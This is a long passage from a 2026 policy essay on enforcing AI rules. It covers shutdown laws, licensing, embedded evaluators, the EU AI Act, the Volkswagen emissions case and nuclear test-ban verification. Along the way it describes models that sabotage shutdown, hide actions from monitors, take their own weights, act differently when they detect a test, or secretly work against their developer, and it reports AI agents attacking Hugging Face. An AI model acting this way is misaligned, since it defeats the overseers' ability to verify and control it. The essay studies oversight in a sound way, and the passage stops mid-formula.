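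Officials could issue an order if unintended behaviour by an AI system caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. They could also act before such harm occurred, for instance if a model sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its actions from monitors or gained unauthorised access to its own weights. Anthropic circulated a much narrower draft bill in October. Tech Trenches reported that the bill would allow only the Commerce Department to ask for a halt, leave the decision to a federal judge, and require the model to pose an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

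Most of the early triggers concern behaviour that only the developer can see. In the Hugging Face case, the department could hardly have ordered OpenAI to stop its agents before 20 July, because OpenAI had not yet identified them as the source. The bill would make companies report incidents, but they can report only those they have noticed. After an order, the developer would have to preserve the model's weights and records, and officials could verify the shutdown through audits, operational data and inspections. Customers would soon notice if a public service were still running, but officials would need access to the company's systems to confirm that a model was no longer running internally.

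The bill may not cover models that a company uses only internally. It applies to systems whose development took more than $100 million of computing power at cloud prices. According to Anadolu, the company must also operate the system, offer it to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from the technology. An internal model has no outside users and earns nothing directly. One of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, so Congress would need to make clear that the bill covers such models.

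Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) lists fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order. A company that barely met the revenue test would earn about $1.4 million a day, so either fine would be crippling. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue earns $20 million in three and a half hours, and might pay the fine to keep a valuable model running while it contested the order.

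Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against an intrusion. The July dates support his view. He also fears that companies would do the minimum the law required and stop competing on safety. That objection is weaker against a requirement to keep a working shutdown mechanism, which a company would need in an emergency with or without a government order.

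### Recall after the weights are public

A shutdown order works because the developer controls the computers the model runs on. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own hardware, and the developer cannot switch those copies off. A car maker can recall faulty cars because each one is a single object, usually with a registered owner, but there is no register of the copies of a model. If a government deleted 99 per cent of 10,000 copies, 100 would remain, and any of them could be duplicated to replace those deleted.

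Even as written, the Kill Switch Act would do little about models with published weights, because it covers only companies that operate a model and offer it as a service. In *AI kill switch bill* (2026), Lieu says the bill is urgent because advanced models with unpublished weights are already breaking into other companies without authorisation. That justifies starting with those models, but published models would need a different law.

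A government could order websites to remove the model's files and cloud companies to stop running it. This would hinder ordinary users more than a determined group with its own chips. Scher considers a stronger measure, chips that run only approved models, but ranks it last among his methods for declared chips. It would not cover unmonitored chips, and its closest precedent, copy protection on films and software, has a poor record. A stolen model creates the same problem as a published one, and Scher doubts that corporate security could withstand a well-resourced state.

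Publishing a model's weights also has safety benefits that a ban would lose. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argued after the attack on his company that AI safety requires open collaboration and broad access to AI for defenders. Developers could preserve some of these benefits by offering a model as a hosted service for several months before publishing its weights. Outsiders could then look for dangerous abilities while the developer could still withdraw the model, although they could not study the effects of further training until they had the weights.

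## Enforcing licences through institutions

A regulator who wants to know how a company uses its own models depends on records that only the company has. Under licensing, an activity is unlawful until the regulator approves it, so the company has to produce the evidence instead of the regulator having to uncover it. If the evidence is missing or weak, the application fails.

In *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale propose "unlawfulness by default" for high-risk systems. Developers would have to show in advance that their technology is not discriminatory, manipulative, unfair or inaccurate, and that its purpose and legal basis are legitimate. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors make a related proposal for the most capable models. They call for a process for setting safety standards,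 a duty to register and report so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and a way to make developers comply. The strictest form of enforcement would require a licence to deploy a model, or even to train one. Governments have long experience of licensing drugs, aircraft and banks in this way.

### The case for relying on institutions

Economic theory offers a reason to expect applicants to cooperate. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that a seller who can prove a product's quality has trouble withholding the proof, because buyers take silence as a sign of low quality. Suppose five developers have models with risk scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a regulator treats any developer who offers no proof as average, at 3. The developers at 1 and 2 gain by proving their scores. The average among the others is then 4, so the developer at 3 also proves its score,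 followed by the one at 4. The regulator can then infer that the last developer's score is 5 without inspecting anyone.

The argument holds only if each developer knows its own risk and can prove it. AI developers often cannot do either, and this matters more than any weakness in the law.

Institutions can also deal with applicants who lie, for example by requiring executives to certify what their companies report. Since 2002, the chief executives of companies listed in the United States have had to certify their financial reports, and one who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison. Regulators could require an AI company's chief executive to certify its training compute, its test results and its internal use of each model. The executive would want written assurances from staff, who would then become witnesses. Inspectors with a right of entry could question these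 staff separately and compare their answers.

A company's breach of its licence is harder to hide when more people know about it, because any of them could report it. If 50 employees know, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting the breach, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or 92 per cent. If AI systems do most of the work and only five people know, the probability falls to 23 per cent. Legal protection and a share of the fine would make each person more likely to report.

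Liability and insurance also give developers a financial reason to be honest. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a motive to inspect the developer, and it can generally refuse a claim if the developer hid something important when buying the policy. A developer that concealed a bad test result could therefore lose its cover for the harm the test predicted. This incentive only works for damage up to the size of the policy and the developer's assets, which a catastrophe could exceed.

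### Drugs, aircraft and banks

Regulators of drugs, aircraft and banks get most of their information from the companies they regulate. They check it differently, but each relies on an established way of measuring.

| Regime | Who produces the evidence | How the agency checks it | Established methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | The company that wants to sell the drug | Reanalyses patient data and inspects trial sites | Randomised trials |
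| Aircraft certification | The manufacturer, with some employees acting for the agency | Reviews selected findings | Flight tests and analysis of possible failures |
| Bank supervision | The bank | Examiners based at the bank read records and question staff | Accounting and stress tests |

An American drug company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before testing a new drug on people and again before selling it. The company designs and pays for the trials. It then submits its conclusions along with data on individual patients, so that the agency's statisticians can repeat the main analyses. Inspectors visit some of the hospitals and compare the submitted data with patients' records.

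This arrangement works because a randomised trial limits how much the applicant can influence the result. Chance decides who receives the drug, and in the strictest trials neither patient nor doctor knows who did. Congress began to require proof of effectiveness in 1962, little more than a decade after researchers started running modern randomised trials. Without these trials, the FDA would have had the same legal powers but much poorer evidence to base its decisions on. Trials still miss some dangers. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a longer trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

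The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates far more, allowing selected Boeing employees to make many of the findings needed to certify an aircraft. At the time of the 737 MAX, an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw roughly 1,500 Boeing staff doing this work. The aircraft had new software that pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was too high. One 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, both after the sensor gave false readings, and 346 people died in total.

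According to the House Transportation Committee's 2020 report, Boeing had evidence of the danger years earlier. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and described the result as catastrophic. The safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the session, and none of them told the agency. Better instruments would have made little difference, because the measurement was already correct and the people responsible for reporting it worked for Boeing, the applicant.

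American bank examiners have some of the strongest powers to obtain information. The law on national banks lets them investigate all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Large banks have examiners on site year-round. About 65 examiners from one agency were working at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when the bank lost roughly $6 billion on derivatives trades in London. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had left the trading portfolio out of routine reports to the agency, and that the examiners had not followed up when the bank repeatedly exceeded its own risk limits.

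Bank supervisors found many of the problems at Silicon Valley Bank but did too little about them. The Federal Reserve's review of the bank's collapse in March 2023 found 31 unresolved warnings, about three times as many as at similar banks. Resident examiners can therefore have nearly complete access and still miss a danger or fail to act on it. An AI regulator would face the same problems with weaker measurements, because no test of a model's capabilities is as well established as bank accounting.

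### How an on-road test exposed Volkswagen

In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University examined two Volkswagen diesel cars that had passed the American emissions test. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, had commissioned the work. It expected clean results and hoped to use them to press for stricter limits in Europe.

The researchers connected portable instruments to the cars' exhaust pipes and drove five routes in California that included motorways, city streets and hills. They also drove one of the Volkswagens, a Passat, about 4,000 km from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. They measured emissions of nitrogen oxides, which were limited to 0.043 grams per kilometre. The other Volkswagen, a Jetta, emitted 15 to 35 times the limit on the five routes. The Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. A diesel BMW tested the same way stayed at or below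 the limit on most routes, so the excess was not common to all diesel engines. Both Volkswagens passed when tested in the California Air Resources Board's laboratory.

The cars' software detected the laboratory test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers, and then switched on the full emission controls. Repeating the official test more often, or with stricter supervision, would have produced the same false result.

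The measurements did not show why the cars behaved differently. After the university published its findings in May 2014, Volkswagen offered technical excuses for more than a year and recalled cars for a software update that did not solve the problem. The regulators then refused to approve its 2016 models without a proper explanation. In August 2015, Volkswagen employees disobeyed their superiors and told the California regulator that the cars controlled emissions differently during tests. The company formally admitted this in September. It had sold about 11 million of these cars worldwide, and in 2017 it agreed to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties.

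Enforcement against Volkswagen required both independent measurement and the threat of losing a licence. Regulators had no reason to doubt the approvals they had already given until the measurements exposed the fraud. Their power over the 2016 models then made the company explain it, when it could otherwise have gone on making excuses.

AI regulators would find it hard to repeat this success. The university could drive Volkswagen's cars without the company's permission, but outsiders cannot run a model that a company uses only internally. The pollutant also had a legal limit in grams and came out of the exhaust on every journey, whereas a model might use a dangerous ability once in a million requests, or only when someone asks for it in the right way. The nearest equivalent to a road test is to examine records of what a model does in real use, and for internal models that means letting outsiders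 into the company.

### Amodei's proposals

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed embedded evaluators, outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access to an AI company. They would check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and study how it trains models as well as the finished models. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down and cited bank supervision as a precedent. His other two steps were coordination among companies in democratic countries, which he thought would partly need government support, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments.

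Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. According to Common Dreams, the proposal would let the government block models it considers unsafe and require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models. In passages quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, Amodei also argues that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued, and that states should remain free to adopt stricter rules in most areas.

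The power to block makes this a form of licensing. Anthropic had proposed this power in June in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, along with safeguards against its misuse. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the accompanying framework would also require a risk report at least every six months and a report to the agency within 15 days of a serious security incident. Under OpenAI's own plan, published eight days earlier, the developer would learn what the outside evaluator thought, but the evaluator could not stop a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out.

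Amodei's critics doubt that Anthropic would support such a law if Congress took it up. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI agrees with many of the proposals, but according to Common Dreams, he noted that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October, which would override some state laws and limit the government's power to block dangerous models. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to an industry that regulates itself and observes that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow. These criticisms are good reasons for a legislature to write the details itself, but they don't show that the proposals would fail as law.

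### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies have begun to admit evaluators without a law requiring it, and the terms show what a company will concede voluntarily. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space and company hardware at Anthropic. They can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks and incidents. It can require redactions within narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to the redactions without revealing what they cover.

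These terms followed a dispute. Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised evaluators independence in September, but as late as 5 October they were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. Other evaluators at Anthropic still have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, has the lowest of three levels of access and needs approval to publish.

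OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes all four choices but finds the terms fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo's six-person team will work at the company for four months. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

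Apollo's agreement is weakest on testimony. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which employees the assessors may speak to. Apollo also cannot publish what those employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team skipped a safety test. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and no document proves it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions, but cannot publish what the engineer said. By contrast, a bank examiner can put a bank's employees under oath without the bank's permission.

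Time limits matter as much as the terms of access. When two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later extended this to six. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output often left out key details or was wrong.

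### The evidence each body can demand

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers over AI developers so far. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information. If these are insufficient, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider then has to give access to the model, including its source code, through programming interfaces or other technical means. Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

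Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The Commission can fine a company for giving it misleading information or refusing access to a model, even if the model turns out to be harmless. However, as adopted in 2024, these articles do not give the Commission the power to search offices unannounced, which it has in competition cases.

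The Commission also depends on companies to report serious incidents. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to do so, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds the scope of this duty uncertain. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software. It has not disclosed whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal the following month. Defining the duty more clearly could solve much of this problem without new technology.

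Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers when it enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the first audits are not due until a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, 2026). Developers must publish a safety framework and send state officials regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. They must report a critical incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Illinois Senate GOP, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026). Employees get confidential reporting channels and whistleblower protection (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises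 the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the law as a shift from self-reporting to independent verification, but the auditor verifies only whether a developer has met its obligations. Since the developer writes its own framework, it could carry out a poor set of tests and still pass. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic already has one framework for complying with California's SB 53 and a separate policy that it treats as the real one. An auditor who checked only the legal framework could miss a breach of the separate policy.

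Two California bills introduced in 2025 deal with the auditors themselves. AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency and let the public report misconduct. SB 813, as introduced, would let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and would give developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over injuries. This is the opposite of Amodei's position on liability. The protection would give companies a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, and victims would bear much of the loss if a certifier was careless.

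Federal arrangements are mostly voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of its text. Each company promises internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive their reports. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore both comply even if one gave its auditor full access and the other provided only documents.

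Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can test models before release under agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House has also prepared a framework for vetting new models, but in August, Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that the White House would share the details only with selected companies. Without those details, outsiders cannot judge whether a model deserved to pass.

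| Arrangement | Evidence available | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Documents, information, access to the model and source code | Can require restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Illinois SB 315 | Risk summaries, incident reports and, from 2028, annual audits | No approval needed before release |
| White House Accord | Whatever the company and its chosen auditor agree | None |
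| CAISI agreements | Models before and after release | None under the voluntary agreements |
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what internal risk teams see, with stated exceptions | None, but it can publish |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, records and staff | None, but it can publish with limits |

Only the Commission has both a legal right to evidence and the power to stop a model. METR probably sees more of a company's daily work than any of the public bodies, but on terms that Anthropic offered and could presumably change. A law could give evaluators like METR a right of access and give an agency the power to act on what they find.

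### Questions that testimony can answer

Documents and witnesses are most useful when someone at the company already knows the answer. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, has listed questions he thinks Congress should make AI companies answer under oath, including which models they are training, how much compute they are using, and whether they have run safety tests with results too embarrassing to publish. Any manager who knows could answer, and lying would be a crime. An email or a former employee could also show whether a developer trained a model to fail a test more convincingly than a long series of experiments on the model.

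Wiblin would also ask what evidence Anthropic has that letting AI build its successors is safe. Testimony can reveal what evidence exists and whether managers ignored it, but it cannot strengthen weak evidence. Volkswagen's engineers knew what their software did, but an AI company's engineers may not know whether a model could help a novice make a weapon, or how it will behave when it no longer detects signs of a test, and in that case further questioning will not produce the answer.

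In its assessment at OpenAI, Apollo will examine four claims about whether models might secretly work against their developer. Each claim requires a different kind of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Training records, and staff who can explain them |
| Strong tests do not bring it out | Experiments on the models |
| Models have not attempted it during internal use | Logs, and software to search them |
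| Reasoning behind it would be detectable | Experiments on the monitoring system |

Documents and interviews could largely settle the first claim and help with the third. The second and fourth require tests, whatever legal powers the assessor has. Anderljung and his co-authors recognised this in 2023. They proposed a licensing regime, but their suggested safety standards began with risk assessments based on evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

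A licensing authority that cannot judge those evaluations risks either approving dangerous models or refusing every applicant. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody knows how to determine reliably what dangers a model will pose. They warn, in a passage quoted by Common Dreams, that case-by-case approval could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". The authority could avoid this by applying Malgieri and Pasquale's rule strictly and refusing every applicant that cannot prove its model is safe. With today's methods, that might mean refusing all of them, which would amount to a pause. Companies and politicians would then press for a standard that at least some applicants could meet.

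The burden of proof decides who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, which is a real advantage for public safety. But it does not make the evidence more conclusive, and this is the main limit on the institutional case.

### Capture and the shortage of staff

Regulators who depend on the industry they oversee for information, money or future jobs risk capture, which means they come to serve that industry. AI evaluators depend on AI companies for nearly everything, because the companies choose them and can decline to invite them back. Public funding, random assignment of auditors and a ban of some years on taking jobs at the audited company would reduce this dependence. These remedies are familiar from finance, and none needs new technology.

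Large companies can also benefit from strict rules if their smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic's June proposal would draw accusations that it was seeking this advantage. Revenue and research-spending thresholds would partly address the objection by exempting most small developers, but large companies could still shape the licensing tests so that their own models pass.

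The shortage of skilled staff is harder to fix. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners but admits the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs used the same comparison to criticise the company. He argued that six people cannot audit a leading AI developer and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. His firm sells security services, so it has an interest in more auditing, but the case of JPMorgan Chase supports his argument. The bank had more than ten times as many examiners from a single agency and still lost billions of dollars on trades the examiners had failed to question.

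Precautions against leaks make the shortage worse. Reuters reports that companies have discussed banning evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If five developers each needed a separate team of 65, they would need 325 specialists in total. Many qualified people already work for the companies, at salaries that a public agency would struggle to match.

Software can partly make up for a shortage of experts. A program that searches training logs for forbidden work lets a small team cover far more material than it could read. But as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack found, such tools make mistakes, and someone has to check their results. Institutions with too few experts therefore depend more on technical tools and are less able to tell when those tools have failed.

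Funding and legislation could still improve matters quickly. Wiblin suggests including proper funding for CAISI in a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence bill, because a president would find such a bill hard to veto. A separate AI law would need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster and 67 to override a veto. He expects the Democrats to hold 56 Senate seats after the November elections, so even 60 votes would require Republican support.

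### The limits of domestic law abroad

All of these powers work only where a government can punish a refusal. The Commission can fine an American or Chinese company that sells models in Europe, because the company has European revenue to protect, but it has no such leverage over a military laboratory that sells nothing there. Illinois cannot enforce an audit in Beijing, and an American congressional committee cannot compel a Chinese official to testify under oath.

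Amodei accepts this limit. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he opposes a unilateral American slowdown while Chinese laboratories are free to advance. He would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons. He thinks a full global pause is unlikely because compliance would be extremely hard to verify.

Of the institutional methods, using informants works best across borders, but informants take great personal risks. An engineer in California who reports a hidden training run can sue if the company retaliates. But an engineer at a Chinese state laboratory who reported one to an American agency could go to prison for espionage, and the agency could do little to protect the engineer's family.

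## Arms control treaties and the means of checking them

Governments have limited some weapons even though they could not compel each other's engineers to testify. The history of these limits is a test of the common claim that rival states cannot agree to restrict AI until they have the technology to verify the restriction. Amodei's doubts about a global pause rest on this claim. Nuclear test bans are the best case to start with, because governments negotiated over them for almost 40 years while the instruments for detecting tests improved.

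### The dispute over underground tests

By the mid-1950s, fallout from nuclear tests in the atmosphere had made a test ban popular. The Soviet Union wanted to stop testing before setting up controls, while the United States wanted the controls first. In July and August 1958, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a ban.

Most kinds of test were easy to detect. According to the CIA's *Policing A Nuclear Test Ban*, the experts agreed that ground stations 2,000 to 3,000 km apart could detect a one-kiloton explosion (equivalent to 1,000 tons of TNT) in the lower atmosphere from its fallout. A deep underground explosion releases no fallout, only seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, note that the experts had data from only one contained underground explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American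 test.

The accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake was to look at the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground should first rise at every station, whereas an earthquake should make it fall at some of them. The number of stations needed therefore depended on how small an explosion the system had to identify.

| Proposal | Control posts | Expected performance |
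|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100 to 110 | Existing earthquake stations would be enough for underground tests |
| British | 160 to 170 | Identifies 90% of events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more |
| American study | About 650 | Identifies 90% of events equivalent to 1 kiloton or more |

The experts recommended a system based on the British proposal. Their report, quoted that December in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would look the same as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to search 100 to 200 square kilometres around each earthquake.

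This agreement lasted less than five months. In January 1959, American negotiators said new tests in Nevada had raised the estimate of the system's threshold from 5 kilotons to about 20. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress to expect 100 to 500 unidentifiable events a year in the Soviet Union and China alone. Albert Latter of RAND calculated that a bomb exploded in a large enough cavity would produce a signal up to 300 times weaker.

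Richards and Zavales show that the American estimates were far too pessimistic. By the early 1970s, it was apparent that the number of Soviet and Chinese earthquakes indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion was close to zero. One source of error was the formula that converts an explosion's seismic magnitude, m, into its yield in kilotons, Y. In 1960, the United States proposed banning underground tests above magnitude 4.75. The yield this allowed depends on the formula:

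| Formula | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|
| American estimate in 1960: m = 3.9 + 0.67 log Y | About 19 kilotons |
| Nevada, published in 1981: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | About 11 kilotons |
| Main Soviet site, published in 1992: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | About 2.5 kilotons |

The limit would therefore have been much stricter for the Soviet Union than American officials believed. In March 1962, American and British experts concluded that Western stations could already detect Soviet events of magnitude 4.75 or slightly less, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1962). They expected the Geneva system to reach 3.75, but not much before 1965. Identifying an event was still harder than detecting it.

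### Inspection quotas and the 1963 treaty

The two sides also disagreed about how many suspicious events foreigners could inspect. The United States first asked for about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union offered three. By early 1963, President Kennedy wanted eight to ten and Khrushchev would allow two or three.

New data suggested that only 10 to 15 unidentified events above magnitude 4.75 would occur in the Soviet Union each year. Suppose there are 12 and one is a secret test. If inspectors choose three at random, they have a 25 per cent chance of visiting the test site, compared with 75 per cent if they choose nine. If four of the 12 are secret tests, three inspections have a 75 per cent chance of including at least one. Even the Soviet offer might therefore have deterred the series of tests that weapons development usually requires, provided inspectors could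 recognise a test site when they reached it.

Whether a 25 per cent chance is good enough is a political question, and Richards and Zavales criticise governments for expecting scientists to answer it. Many influential people did not want a complete ban. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff supported even a partial treaty only if an extensive underground test programme continued.

The treaty signed in August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Underground tests remained legal unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders, according to NTI, a nuclear security non-profit. The treaty had no verification provisions because the parties assumed that national technical means, a state's own sensors and intelligence, would be enough. They had banned the tests they could easily detect. Over the next three decades, the nuclear powers carried out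 more than 1,500 underground tests.

### Research that followed the political demand

The failure to agree on underground tests greatly increased spending on seismology. In 1959, an American panel recommended about $18 million a year for better instruments and research, when the field had been receiving about $0.7 million. Congress provided the money, much of it through a Defense Department programme called Project Vela. One result was a standard network of about 125 stations, most of them outside the United States.

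Researchers soon found that the first movement of the ground was an unreliable sign, because background noise often hid it. Comparing two kinds of seismic wave worked better. When an earthquake and an explosion send equally strong waves through the Earth's interior, the earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times as large. Cavities proved harder to use than Latter's theory implied. By 1965, an American project had spent more than $3.2 million on a cavity for a test of just 0.1 kilotons and had not started building it.

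By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground tests to the standard the United States had wanted in 1963. But governments did not agree on a comprehensive ban until 1996, so better instruments were not enough to secure one.

In the meantime, the two superpowers signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. They had not settled how to measure yields, and this time the research came after the agreement. Ringdal and Marshall (1989) report that the treaty led to considerable work on the problem. By the formulas above, a legal 150-kiloton explosion at the main Soviet site would have a magnitude of about 6.1, which the Nevada formula would convert to roughly 470 kilotons. An analyst who ignored the difference in geology would wrongly conclude that the Soviet Union had seriously violated the treaty.

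Neither country ratified the treaty for many years, although both announced in 1976 that they would observe the limit, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*. In 1987, weapons scientists from both countries met to resolve the dispute over verification. Their meeting led to two explosions, one in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, with both sides measuring the yield on site, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*.

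The Americans favoured CORRTEX, which uses a cable buried near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the wave's speed indicates the yield. After the second explosion, in September 1988, the White House said that the experiments had demonstrated the method's effectiveness and should allow the Soviet Union to accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). The treaty entered into force in December 1990, more than 16 years after it was signed. The Arms Control Association lists on-site yield measurements, seismic monitoring and inspections among the treaty's verification methods.

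Work on monitoring a complete ban on nuclear tests also began long before governments were ready to sign one. An international group of scientific experts started designing a seismic monitoring system in 1976. The Conference on Disarmament recorded that, by 1984, experts from 30 states had taken part in the group's latest round of work. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for 50 primary seismic stations, which send data continuously, and 120 auxiliary stations, which send it on request. Richards and Zavales put the primary network's detection threshold at about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America. The treaty also provides for 80 radionuclide stations, 60 stations that detect low-frequency sound in the air, and 11 that detect sound under water.

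The network has been partly operational since 1995, and it detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, which yielded less than one kiloton. Despite this working monitoring system, the treaty had still not entered into force by 2025, because several of the 44 states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, had not ratified it.

### Counting what satellites could see

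In 1964, the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their numbers of missiles and bombers and allow inspections on their territory. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately doubted that they could accept such inspections either. Eight years later, the two countries signed SALT I, an interim agreement that limited missile launchers and relied on satellites instead of inspectors to check compliance.

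*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes the change to better satellite surveillance. Satellites could photograph missile silos, which took a long time to build and could not move, but they could not reliably count the missiles themselves. SALT I therefore limited silos and submarine launch tubes. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, each side also promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means of verification or impede them by deliberate concealment.

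Satellites were probably necessary for this agreement, but the balance of weapons had also changed. The United States had been recovering film from spy satellites since 1960, but a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with far fewer weapons than the United States. By 1972, the Soviet Union had caught up in launchers. Arms control also had little to do with the satellites' development, since both governments had built them to find targets and gather intelligence.

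Counting launchers did not limit the number of warheads. The United States could triple the warheads in a silo without breaking the agreement by replacing a single-warhead missile with a Minuteman III, which carried three. Compute thresholds for AI have a similar weakness.

Satellite images also could not always show what a silo was for. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* lists special-purpose Soviet silos among the alleged violations. The Soviet Union said they were launch-control centres, and American officials accepted this only after years of discussion.

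### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman argue that such agreements are rare because inspections must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the other side gains a military advantage. For some weapons, no level of inspection meets both conditions.

They set this out as a bargaining model between a state that might arm and another that monitors it. Leaving out the discount on future gains, an agreement can deter secret arming if:

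[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

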